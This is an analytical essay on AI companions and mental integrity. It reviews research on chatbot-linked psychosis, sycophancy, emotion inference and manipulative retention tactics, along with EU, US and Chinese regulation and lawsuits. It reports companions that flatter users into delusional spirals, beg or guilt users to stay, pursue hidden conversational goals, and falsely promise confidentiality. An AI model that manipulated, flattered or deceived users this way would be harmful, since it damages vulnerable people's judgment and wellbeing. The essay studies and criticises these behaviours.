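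*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. *DelusionEval* (2026) then tested newer chatbots on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, checking the chatbots' replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. The newer chatbots still showed such behaviour.

A support group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). These collections are good evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, but we cannot use them to estimate how often, because people joined them after being harmed and for that reason. The study of 19 users also excluded logs that showed no delusions.

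### How common is it, and does the illness come first?

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) provide the best estimate from medical records of how often chatbots worsen psychotic symptoms. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, they searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. A chatbot appeared to have made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 of them, or 0.013%. The true number could be higher, since a case counted only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and recorded it.

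Bergson and colleagues say that their figure converges with one from OpenAI, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users. But the two figures measure different things, because OpenAI counted people who showed such signs for any reason, and many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. At 700 million weekly users, 0.07% would be almost half a million people, which is a good reason to train a chatbot to respond carefully to delusions even if it did not cause them.

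The Vanderbilt researchers also tried to separate causing an illness from worsening one. They classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and as a "catalyst" of new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six others, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Seventeen of the 28 people were having their first psychotic episode. This is compatible with the chatbot mostly amplifying existing symptoms, since symptoms often develop for some time before anyone sees a doctor. People may be especially vulnerable at this early stage.

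All but four of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. By then, far more people were using chatbots and doctors were more likely to ask about them, so the timing alone doesn't show that GPT-4o was responsible. Bergson and colleagues accept that their study can't establish causation.

People at risk of psychosis may also seek out chatbots more. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used AI, 22% of people with an elevated risk score used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Depending on the question, 13% to 31% of the higher-risk group reported delusion-related experiences with AI, such as using it to reinforce paranoid beliefs. A single survey cannot show whether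 heavy use raised their risk or their symptoms led them to use chatbots more.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour both matter: a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively, and its sycophancy and false statements then reinforce the person's ideas. This fits the case reports and the Vanderbilt figures, although it remains a hypothesis.

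A company can still be at fault if its chatbot only worsens an illness that someone already had. Bublitz and Merkel thought words deserved less concern than electrodes because people can question what they hear. Someone in the early stages of psychosis is losing that ability, so the difference between words and electrodes is much smaller for them. A severe delusion is also "sufficiently adverse" on any reasonable reading of the phrase, no matter who first suggested the delusion.

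### When a chatbot corrects a false belief

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* cites the same research as evidence that chatbots can tailor messages to individuals, which it treats as a risk. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are also encouraging, because people who talked to the critical chatbot were then more willing to apologise than those who talked to the flattering one.

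Any standard that condemns influence as such would also condemn helpful corrections. Giving up a conspiracy theory can change what a person thinks about doctors, elections and their own relatives. If the size of the change were enough to make it interference, a chatbot that patiently presented good evidence would be as much at fault as one that reinforced a delusion. Banning AI from discussing important beliefs would not help, because users would lose the corrections along with the distortions.

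Douglas's criterion handles the contrast better, since it permits a large change if the process responds to reasons for it. Someone who drops a conspiracy theory because the evidence is bad has used their own judgment, but not if they drop it because the companion responds sulkily whenever they mention it, even though the new belief is true.

But engaging a person's reasoning may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a mathematical model to argue that sycophancy could lead even an ideal Bayesian, someone who always adjusts their confidence by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, into a delusional spiral. The model doesn't show how often real people spiral, but if it is right, a chatbot can badly mislead someone without bypassing their reasoning. A usable standard would therefore also have to cover how the system selects what it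 tells people, and whether it would have told them the opposite if they had started from the opposite view.

### Systems that infer emotion

Besides responding to what users say outright, an affective system may guess how they feel and respond to the guess. Such guesses have a weak basis when they come from faces. A large 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues found no one-to-one match between facial movements and emotions. For example, a person may scowl out of anger or while trying to read small print.

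A different difficulty with text is deciding what counts as a correct answer. Researchers usually ask several people to label the emotion in a message and treat the most common label as the truth. If three readers see annoyance in a user's message "fine, whatever" and two see sadness, a system that answers "annoyance" is marked correct, even if the user was sad.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, builds an argument for *affective sovereignty* on this problem. Affective sovereignty is the principle that people have the final say over what their own emotions mean. Kim, who introduced the term in 2026, based it on autonomy and dignity. Inoshita wants to derive it from the limits of measurement instead, in four steps:

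1. Treat the meaning of a message as the whole spread of labels that readers would give it, such as 60% annoyance and 40% sadness.
2. Some of the disagreement comes from having asked too few readers and would shrink if we asked more. The rest would remain however many we asked.
3. With the number of readers that researchers can realistically recruit, nobody can reliably estimate the remaining disagreement for a single message. A system that reports 95% confidence has therefore not shown that it has recovered the meaning.
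4. A system that can't recover something should not have authority over it. This step is a moral premise, as Inoshita acknowledges.

Disagreement among readers shows that outsiders can't settle what someone feels, which is a good reason not to treat the system's judgment as final. It is less clear that this is a reason to defer to the user, because people misjudge their own feelings too. A friend sometimes notices that we are jealous before we do. Inoshita therefore also relies on the claim that people have better access than a system to the context that gives their emotions meaning. That is usually true, though it may not be during a manic episode.

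Under affective sovereignty, a companion could suggest that a user sounds jealous, but it would have to stop treating this as a fact if the user rejected it. The rule is sensible, but it does not prevent steering. A company could test several tones of voice on a user and keep whichever one led to the longest chats, without ever labelling an emotion that the user could correct.

Much less is known about whether companies use inferred moods to steer people. The apps in the farewell study reacted to an explicit goodbye, so they didn't need to infer anyone's feelings. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* is somewhat more relevant. For a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion that kept profiles of them and had a hidden goal for each conversation. Some felt pushed when it kept asking how something had made them feel, although they also set limits and changed the subject. When the researchers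 revealed the goals and profiles, some participants felt more in control, while others felt that they had seen the puppet strings.

The study shows that a companion can pursue a hidden goal for weeks, and that people react very differently to finding out. It does not show that knowing someone's mood makes steering them more effective. Researchers could test this by comparing a companion that adapts to the user's apparent mood with an otherwise identical one that does not.

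### Design, engagement or approval?

An AI companion might beg its user to stay because a designer instructed it to. It might also do so because the company trained it on replies that kept people chatting or that users rated highly, without anyone deciding that it should beg.

People often take the farewell study as evidence of the first two causes. The five apps that used the tactics all sold premium features, and three also showed advertisements. Flourish, which did neither, did not use the tactics. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. This fits the idea that commercial incentives lead to manipulation, but Flourish is only one app, and it also differs from the others in being designed for mental health.

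Some of the replies may have a more innocent explanation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such apps. A character who grabs the user's arm may be imitating a possessive boyfriend from a romance novel. The company would still be responsible for its product's behaviour, but would not have planned it. The researchers say they don't know whether the tactics come from developers' instructions, optimisation or side effects of training.

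Training on user approval is a more likely cause of sycophancy. Companies commonly train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will prefer, then reward the chatbot for replies that score well. People prefer flattery in experiments, and users gave more thumbs-up ratings to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged. Training a chatbot directly on those ratings would tend to reward flattery.

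But the result was less clear when Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a distorting reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to choose among them. This barely changed the rate of distorting replies. The model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the effect of approval. Even so, it did not reliably reject the distorting replies. The test covered one company's model and artificial prompts, so approval may have a stronger effect elsewhere.

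The evidence therefore makes manipulative behaviour much easier to identify than its cause. The behaviour is avoidable, since Flourish avoided it. To find the cause in a particular product, an investigator would need the instructions the company gave its model and the measures it used to choose between versions. The remedy depends on the cause, because a company can quickly delete an instruction, but behaviour that comes from training may return in the next model.

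It matters less for deciding whether the company is responsible, if companies are accountable for effects they could have foreseen. The audit of farewells has been public since August 2025, so a company that still sends such messages can hardly say it did not foresee their effects.

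## What does existing law require of companion makers?

Most of the laws that govern companion makers don't mention mental integrity, but they protect parts of it through areas such as consumer protection, product safety and suicide prevention. A maker may be morally responsible for its companion's effect on users without having broken any law, for example if the companion begs users to stay whenever they say goodbye and the maker can see this in its own logs.

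### Whom the right binds

Human rights law mainly binds states. If the police secretly drugged a suspect to make him talkative, he could complain to the European Court of Human Rights once the national courts had rejected his case. The songwriter could not bring a complaint there against her companion's maker, because individuals can complain only against states that have joined the Convention.

But a state can also breach the Convention by failing to protect people from each other. Lawyers call the duty to protect them a *positive obligation*. Croatia lost the case about the mathematics teacher's insults because its authorities had not responded adequately. The duty can also cover harm by companies. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), a privately owned tannery-waste plant gave off fumes a few metres from a family's home. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because the authorities had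 not done enough to protect the family.

A state that ignored serious, well-documented harm from companions might breach Article 8 in the same way, though the case would be hard to win. The harm would have to be "sufficiently adverse", and governments have wide discretion over how they protect people. Many could also point to a law that already applies to chatbots. A successful applicant would get a judgment against the state, so the companion would stay the same until the state acted.

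A legislature can act sooner by binding companies directly, and it can cite the right as its reason. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Its preamble bases these limits partly on Article 3(1) of the Charter, which protects physical and mental integrity.

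In *Defending Minds From Algorithms*, published in Millennium Post, the Indian legal scholars Krishna Deo Singh Chauhan and Sidharth Chauhan propose a separate constitutional right to mental integrity. It would have *horizontal* application, so people could enforce it against companies and other private parties as well as the state. They start from *Puttaswamy*, in which India's Supreme Court recognised a fundamental right to privacy. The judgment connects privacy with dignity and autonomy, but its vocabulary comes mostly from worries about intrusion, disclosure and surveillance, and a companion can steer its user's decisions without leaking any information.

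The two scholars accept that data protection, consumer, tort and contract law all help, but think each addresses only part of the problem. A right to mental integrity would justify duties on companies at the design stage, and it could apply even where users had formally consented and nobody could prove deception.

Applying the right to private parties is less radical in India than in many countries, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that people can enforce some fundamental rights against private parties. What the right would forbid is less clear. The scholars describe influence that bypasses reasoning in ways people cannot detect or resist, which would exclude the flattery that the songwriter sees through. Companies and contented users also have rights, so a judge would have to weigh one private party's rights against another's without a statute defining which influences count.

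### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act already bans certain manipulative AI systems. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, a regulator has to establish four things.

The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. In an analysis of companions, DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, cite European Commission guidelines that describe manipulative techniques as designed to influence behaviour, usually by exploiting people's biases and vulnerabilities. The clinic reads "purposefully" as referring to the product's intended use, not its developers' intentions. On this reading, if a companion begged users to stay, the company could not excuse this by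 saying that the companion had learned the behaviour in training.

To fall under the ban, a system must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour, so nobody has to prove that its maker intended the distortion. But a chatbot that left its user anxious every evening without changing what the user did would fall outside the ban, however bad the anxiety was.

*An impaired decision.* The system must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A companion that promises "one more thing" when it has nothing to add fits this well, because the user stays on the basis of a falsehood. Appeals to guilt are harder to fit. Someone who stays because the companion sounds hurt may know every relevant fact, and the company would say the decision was informed. The clinic replies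 that a user can see through a deception and still be "so caught into the play that she struggles to resist".

The distortion must cause *significant harm* or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm. From the Commission's examples, the clinic concludes that a companion meets this threshold when it creates a dependency or addiction that can lead to self-harm or harm to others. The extra minute and a half of chatting in the farewell study falls far short of that. However, the small average effects in the trials do not show that a company complies, because the Act covers harm to a particular person or group.

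A companion would probably meet all four conditions if it learned that a depressed man feared being abandoned, told him whenever he tried to log off that it would disappear, and kept him up at night until he lost his job. The songwriter's companion, which tells her that her songs are wonderful, would not meet the harm condition and might not meet any of the others.

### Vulnerable users and emotion recognition

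Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. For the ban to apply, there must also be distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not use any particular technique. The ban could therefore cover a companion that openly played on a child's wish to be liked.

The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the clinic, the guidelines exclude people who are merely lonely or grieving, although these are the people most likely to want a companion. The Commission has reason to set a limit, because almost everyone is vulnerable to something and the ban carries heavy fines, but this limit suits companions poorly. The provision doesn't protect a widower who has stopped seeing his friends, for example, unless he is also disabled, poor or old enough for his age to matter.

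Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An employer therefore may not use software that listens to call-centre workers for signs of irritation. The ban does not cover a companion that guesses from typed messages that its user is sad, because the user is at home and text is not biometric. The American neural-data laws similarly depend on the instrument used rather than on what someone learns with it.

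The July amendment did not change these three bans. It gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power, with some exceptions, to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The Office will therefore usually supervise a chatbot like ChatGPT, while national authorities will generally still supervise a small companion app that uses another company's model. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment also gives companies 16 more months to meet the duties for one group of "high-risk" uses, which includes emotion recognition outside work and education.

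The two new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover a system if its purpose is to produce the forbidden images, and also if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Neither ban requires proof of significant harm. Although they don't concern companions, a ban on manipulative companions could use the same wording. An investigator could then test a product by saying goodbye to it two hundred times and checking its replies for manipulation. A legislature would still have to define the forbidden output, which is much harder for a manipulative sentence than for a nude image.

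### BEUC's case for recognising psychological harm

The clinic and BEUC argue that EU law covers psychological harm in theory but often fails to protect people from it in practice. The guidelines mention such harm, but the threshold of significant harm in effect permits manipulation until someone becomes dependent or gets hurt. The clinic and BEUC want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms in themselves, without requiring proof of physical injury. They suggest borrowing World Health Organization definitions, which they say would give "concrete meaning to the protection of mental integrity".

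To support this, the researchers spent six weeks talking to three apps, posing as a different invented user on each. Replika awarded points for every message, and more for longer and bolder ones. It pressed the user to buy a subscription when emotional or sexual engagement was high. A "therapist" on Character.AI promised to keep conversations confidential despite signs of serious danger, and the company sent reminder emails when the user stayed away. Snapchat's My AI refused romance with a minor and kept referring her to real people.

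The tests cannot rank the apps, because the apps also differed in persona. They also cannot show psychological harm, because the users were fictional. They do show what a regulator could find with three accounts and a few dozen evenings of testing. Replika had the most immersive and commercially insistent design but also the most effective safeguards against self-harm, so a regulator who checked only the safeguards would have passed it.

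BEUC's argument is strongest on compensation. The clinic objects that EU product liability law lets people claim for personal injury but not for psychological harm. A new directive will change this for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A user diagnosed with depression could claim if she proved that a defect had caused it. Misery without a diagnosis would not qualify, although the European Court of Human Rights does not require a diagnosis under Article 8.

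In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the AI companion Replika €5 million for processing people's data without a valid legal basis, having an inadequate privacy policy and checking users' ages poorly. The fine was for how the company handled what users told the companion and did not address the companion's replies.

### American statutes

The United States has no federal law on companions, but some states have passed laws on chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 of the bills had become law.

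In 2025, New York and California became the first states to regulate AI companions. New York requires makers of AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they are talking to a computer. California's SB 243 requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is an AI whenever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. California lets injured users sue, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

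An early version of SB 243 would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which make loot boxes hard to quit, but the legislature removed that provision. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes that industry had requested, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people can protect themselves if they know they are talking to an AI. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, question this assumption because a companion can gradually weaken a user's judgment while the notice stays the same. Evidence on sycophancy partly supports them, since telling people that advice came from an AI did not make it less convincing. But disclosure helps the few users who mistake a companion for a person, and it costs companies almost nothing.

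Two later laws, in Oregon and Washington, go further. From January 2027, they will forbid companions to use certain manipulative tactics on minors. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) gives reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment as examples. De Freitas and colleagues found messages similar to the second example when they said goodbye to companion apps. These provisions do not apply when a companion sends the same message to an adult.

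The states' focus on children is partly strategic. A December 2025 White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says several states wrote their bills with that exception in mind. The focus also fits most people's view that paternalism is more acceptable toward children than toward adults. But JCOTS finds documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors, so the focus does not match the evidence on harm especially well.

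Bills in Congress follow the same pattern. As of August 2026, the House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and reminders to take breaks. The GUARD Act, still at an early stage, would bar minors from using AI companions and require age verification. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companions for safety. According to Just Security, that inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later.

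JCOTS itself recommends rules closer to a mental integrity standard, though Virginia has not enacted any of them. By default, chatbots would flatter less and avoid romance and imitating human feeling, but adults could opt in to these behaviors. Leaving a chat would have to be as easy as staying. These rules would protect people from influence they did not ask for and respect the cognitive liberty of people who want it. They would apply to every chatbot, because JCOTS sees no useful distinction between a product sold as a companion and one that people use as one.

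### The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had fallen in love with one of the app's characters and that the company had released an experimental product without proper safeguards against sexual and suicidal conversations with teenagers.

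Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product subject to product liability law to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app and not ideas expressed in the conversations. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so she did not find that the app had caused the boy's death. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left causation undecided.

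The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI neglected safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot repeatedly urged him to seek help.

If courts accept arguments like these, they will protect one part of mental integrity well, because they can award damages for design choices that no statute mentions. But tort suits usually come only after a serious injury. State attorneys general can act earlier. Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI, which JCOTS summarises, alleges that the app hooks minors with deceptive and addictive design. Florida alleges that OpenAI led consumers to think ChatGPT has clinical expertise. Neither theory requires proof that a chatbot caused a particular death.

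### The free-speech defence

Companion makers in the United States can raise a free speech defence that they would find much harder to use elsewhere. The First Amendment forbids the government to restrict speech, and a court uses government power when it orders a company to pay damages for what it said. Character.AI's maker therefore argued that the Constitution protected its chatbots' conversations, much as it protects a novel that depicts a death.

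The free speech argument has two forms. One treats the company as the speaker, which is odd because nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words or knew what they would be. The other, which Volokh and Bambauer make, relies on users' right to receive information. Judge Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and because the case settled, no higher court will review it.

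The legal risk of a rule based on mental integrity depends largely on whether it regulates design or content. A state can probably require a company to let people close an app with one tap. A ban on saying "You're leaving already?" to adults is riskier because it forbids particular words, and companions influence people mostly through words. A state could reply that the law has always punished fraud and threats, which also consist of words. It could add that a company is hardly expressing an opinion when it keeps a message because tests showed that it delays people from leaving.

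Defenders of mental integrity have their own reason to want some such limit, since it also guards against official censorship of AI conversations.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China regulates dependence directly. It was unclear whether the December 2025 draft of its rules would cover only companions or nearly all chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants, educational tools and similar services, unless these also involve such interaction.

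The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) has translated the final text in full as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 forbids companies from pandering to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 forbids companies from making replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service.

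Some of the other duties are much more concrete:

- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to prevent it.
- After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user of the time. If it detects signs of excessive dependence, it must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI.
- If a user is clearly in danger, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
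- Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under fourteen need a parent's consent for other companion services.
- A company must assess its service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.

The rule on leaving addresses the farewell problem more directly than anything in European or American law, and it covers adults. The rule on dependence is less clear. In the Japanese translation, a company seems to break the rule only if it both induces dependence and damages relationships, while in Just Security's English summary either is enough. On the first reading, the rule would not protect an isolated user with no relationships left to damage. Just Security also points out that dependence is not a separate item in the safety assessment, so an inspector might learn how long people use the app but not whether they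 could stop.

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a legal critique of China's rules, object that the rules identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion. They propose adding a user's mental condition as a criterion, which would cover many of the people whom the European guidelines leave out.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) that applies only when someone's life or health has suffered. Regulators can also suspend a service, which probably explains why the largest companies reacted so strongly. In early July, Doubao and Qwen, which together had about 500 million monthly users, announced that they would close their user-made characters. People had about ten days to part with companions they had talked to for years, including some modelled on dead relatives. The rules require advance notice when a service ends but don't specify how much.

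A law against emotional dependence caused a good deal of grief by forcing a sudden withdrawal, and it overrode the cognitive liberty of adults who were content. Just Security adds that smaller apps kept operating, so users may move to products with weaker safeguards. A longer transition would have avoided some of the harm while keeping the rule.

Article 8 also forbids content that goes against "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", and companies must choose their training data accordingly. The law that bars a companion in China from manipulating its user for profit therefore also keeps it from discussing politics freely, and this restriction itself threatens freedom of thought.

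### How much of mental integrity the rules cover

| Law | Disclosure | Crisis procedures | Design | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Users must know it is an AI, unless this is obvious | None specific to companions | Bans manipulation and exploitation that cause significant harm | Matters only as harm |
| New York | Regular reminders | Yes | Little | Suicidal thinking |
| California | If a reasonable person might be misled | Yes | Break reminders and sexual content, for minors | Suicidal thinking |
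| Oregon and Washington, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Bans some manipulative tactics, for minors | Suicidal thinking |
| China | Yes, with extra reminders | Yes, including calls to a contact | Bans dependence as a goal and obstacles to leaving | Dependence and extreme distress |

Disclosure requirements do the least to protect mental integrity. They help people decide whether to let a system influence them, but they don't limit that influence. Crisis procedures can save lives, but they respond to a user's distress whether or not the companion contributed to it. A company could follow them perfectly while its companion routinely makes users feel guilty about going to bed.

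Rules on design cover more because they deal with how the influence works. Oregon, Washington and China name particular practices, so a company can tell in advance what to avoid, though it may invent an unlisted tactic. The EU's wording is general enough to cover new tactics, but a regulator can act only if significant harm is at least likely.

Rules about the user's state of mind come closest to what the right to mental integrity protects. They are also the most demanding, because companies must monitor users for signs of dependence that researchers cannot yet measure well. A company that monitors users closely enough to notice dependence has to keep very private information about them, and it also learns how to cause dependence. China reduces this risk a little by barring companies from training models on sensitive conversations without separate consent.

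Existing law mostly doesn't cover interference that feels pleasant. If a company secretly tuned its chatbot to make adults slightly happier without changing their behavior, the European ban would not apply, and neither would the main duties in the American statutes. China's rule against making control of users' psychology a goal might apply, if a regulator were willing to treat improving users' mood as a form of control.

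## Can mental integrity be turned into a test that evaluators can apply?

If a legislature banned companies from interfering with users' minds, inspectors would have to check whether products complied. They could count how often an AI companion begged users to stay, but to count infringements of mental integrity, they would need criteria for recognizing one in a transcript or a company's records. Two proposals from 2026 offer criteria, one for influence on the mind and the other for software that guesses a person's mental states.

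### Cognitive integrity

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* proposes a standard called *cognitive integrity* for chatbots and social media. The think tank defines it as people's capacity to direct their own attention, decisions, critical thinking and emotions towards their own goals, without an outside system steering them. Other people and things may still influence them, since nobody could grow up otherwise. But the influence has to work through a process that a person can, at least in principle:

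- become aware of
- evaluate against their own goals
- contest.

The system must also not exploit its knowledge of people's cognitive weaknesses, or its power over them, in ways that bypass deliberation.

The songwriter whose companion praises every song can notice the flattery and evaluate it, but whether she can contest it depends on the product. If she tells the companion to be harsher and it keeps praising everything, all she can do is leave. Theories of manipulation don't usually treat the ability to contest influence as a separate requirement. It is easy to test, because an inspector can ask a companion to stop doing something and see whether it does.

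The Centre for Future Generations' proposal would also change what a regulator has to prove. Depression has many causes, so a company can always blame something other than its product. Under the proposal, a regulator would only need to show that a particular feature acts on a known pathway to harm. For example, experiments have shown that certain replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. The regulator would not need to find a user whom these replies had made ill before objecting to an app that sends them.

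This is a sensible burden of proof for the worst features, but evidence that a feature can influence people does not show how much it influences them. Like Klenk's account of manipulation, the standard would still need a threshold of significance.

The words "in principle" are a bigger problem. A user could in principle learn about any technique if the company published it, so a lenient evaluator would pass almost everything. A strict evaluator might fail the green prison walls, since the prisoners cannot observe how the colour calms them. The proposal does not specify how easily users must be able to notice an influence, or whether noticing the words is enough when the company's purpose is hidden.

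The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* is more helpful on vulnerability, which it describes as "a gradient along which all users fall". Age, mental illness, isolation, a crisis or a major life change all move people along it. An evaluator could therefore count a widower's loneliness as a vulnerability, although the European guidelines on manipulative AI leave it out.

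### Horiuchi's seven questions

Horiuchi's scheme is closer to a procedure. It applies when a technology produces a score, label or other representation that someone treats as evidence about a person's mind and that can be linked to that person. An AI companion's hidden note that a user seems lonely would count, even if the company labelled it "engagement risk". A heart-rate reading would not count until someone turned it into a measure of anxiety.

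An inference can fall under the scheme without being true. Horiuchi distinguishes the harm of a wrong inference from the harm of a correct one. An employer may reject a calm applicant because software misclassified her as unstable, or a company may correctly infer that a user fears abandonment and use that against him. Greater accuracy reduces the first danger but increases the second. Companies would therefore have a duty to check and explain their inferences and to limit how they use them.

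An evaluator goes through seven questions, which in simplified form are:

1. Does a technology infer something about an identifiable person's mind?
2. Does the system act on the inference automatically, without valid consent, in a way that can redirect the person's body, treatment, communication or an important choice?
3. Is any part of this hidden from the person?
4. Does the inference feed into a major decision, such as one about a job, insurance or schooling?
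5. Would refusing cost the person a lot, with no equivalent alternative?
6. Does the case involve invasive or continuous monitoring, close integration with the body, disclosure of a sensitive trait to others, or a vulnerable person?
7. Could a mistaken intervention foreseeably do serious damage that is hard to undo?

Evaluators check the answers for specific grounds for a ban rather than adding them up. A practice that intervenes automatically without consent is presumptively banned, and only a narrow exception can lift the ban. A practice is also banned if it meets all three of these conditions: it is hidden or too hard to refuse, it concerns a *core attribute* such as mental health or religion, and it is used for either a major decision or personalised manipulation.

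The scheme sorts everything else into three tiers of duty. Tier 3 covers major decisions, refusals that would leave the person worse off, and serious errors. It requires independent review and a way to challenge the inference. Tier 2 covers the conditions in the sixth question and requires, among other things, that users renew their permission. Tier 1 covers the rest, such as a mood diary that never leaves the user's phone. The diary's maker would have to let the user delete the inferences and explain their limits.

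Horiuchi tests the scheme on matched cases. The employer's "emotionally unstable" score falls in Tier 3 and carries the same duties whether it comes from a brain sensor or from the applicant's writing. Horiuchi then changes the brain-sensor case one feature at a time, by making the sensor invasive, integrating it closely with the body, or letting the system intervene on its own. Each change adds duties, such as safe removal or an emergency stop.

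Matched cases are a good way to check whether a test responds to the right features, much as Douglas's housemate cases isolate one possible wrong at a time. They show that a scheme is consistent, but not that its thresholds are in the right places. Horiuchi accepts this and calls the thresholds provisional.

For companion apps, the scheme works well in some cases and not at all in others. Suppose an app secretly infers that a user fears abandonment and threatens to leave whenever he considers cancelling. The presumptive ban applies because the inference reveals a vulnerability, which makes it a core attribute, and the company hides the inference and uses it to manipulate him. But an app that begs every user to stay need not infer anything about them, so it would fall outside the scheme at the first question, even though the user would get the same message.

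The definition of personalised manipulation also has a gap, because it covers only systems *designed* to exploit a weakness in order to impair reflective choice. If an AI companion learned to do this in training, the company could say that nobody designed it to.

### What evaluators can measure now

Benchmarks can show how a chatbot responds to people who seem to be getting attached to it. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used language models to write 368 messages based on 53 Reddit posts about bonds with AI. One reads, "I feel like you're the only one who truly understands me". They sent the messages to four models from mid-2025 and had a fifth, Qwen-3, rate the replies.

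Traits such as flattery, claims to human feelings and attempts to prolong the chat counted as reinforcing companionship, while traits such as pointing the user to friends or professionals counted as setting boundaries. All four models reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma 3 was the most one-sided and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or lover. But when users revealed loneliness or grief, it set as few boundaries as Gemma, and OpenAI's o3-mini set more.

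Kaffee and colleagues' benchmark rates how a chatbot responds to a single message, but someone still has to decide which responses are wrong. They worry that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable, yet a grieving person who gets sympathy without a referral may have got what they needed. The benchmark also counts follow-up questions as a way of retaining users, though good friends ask plenty of those too.

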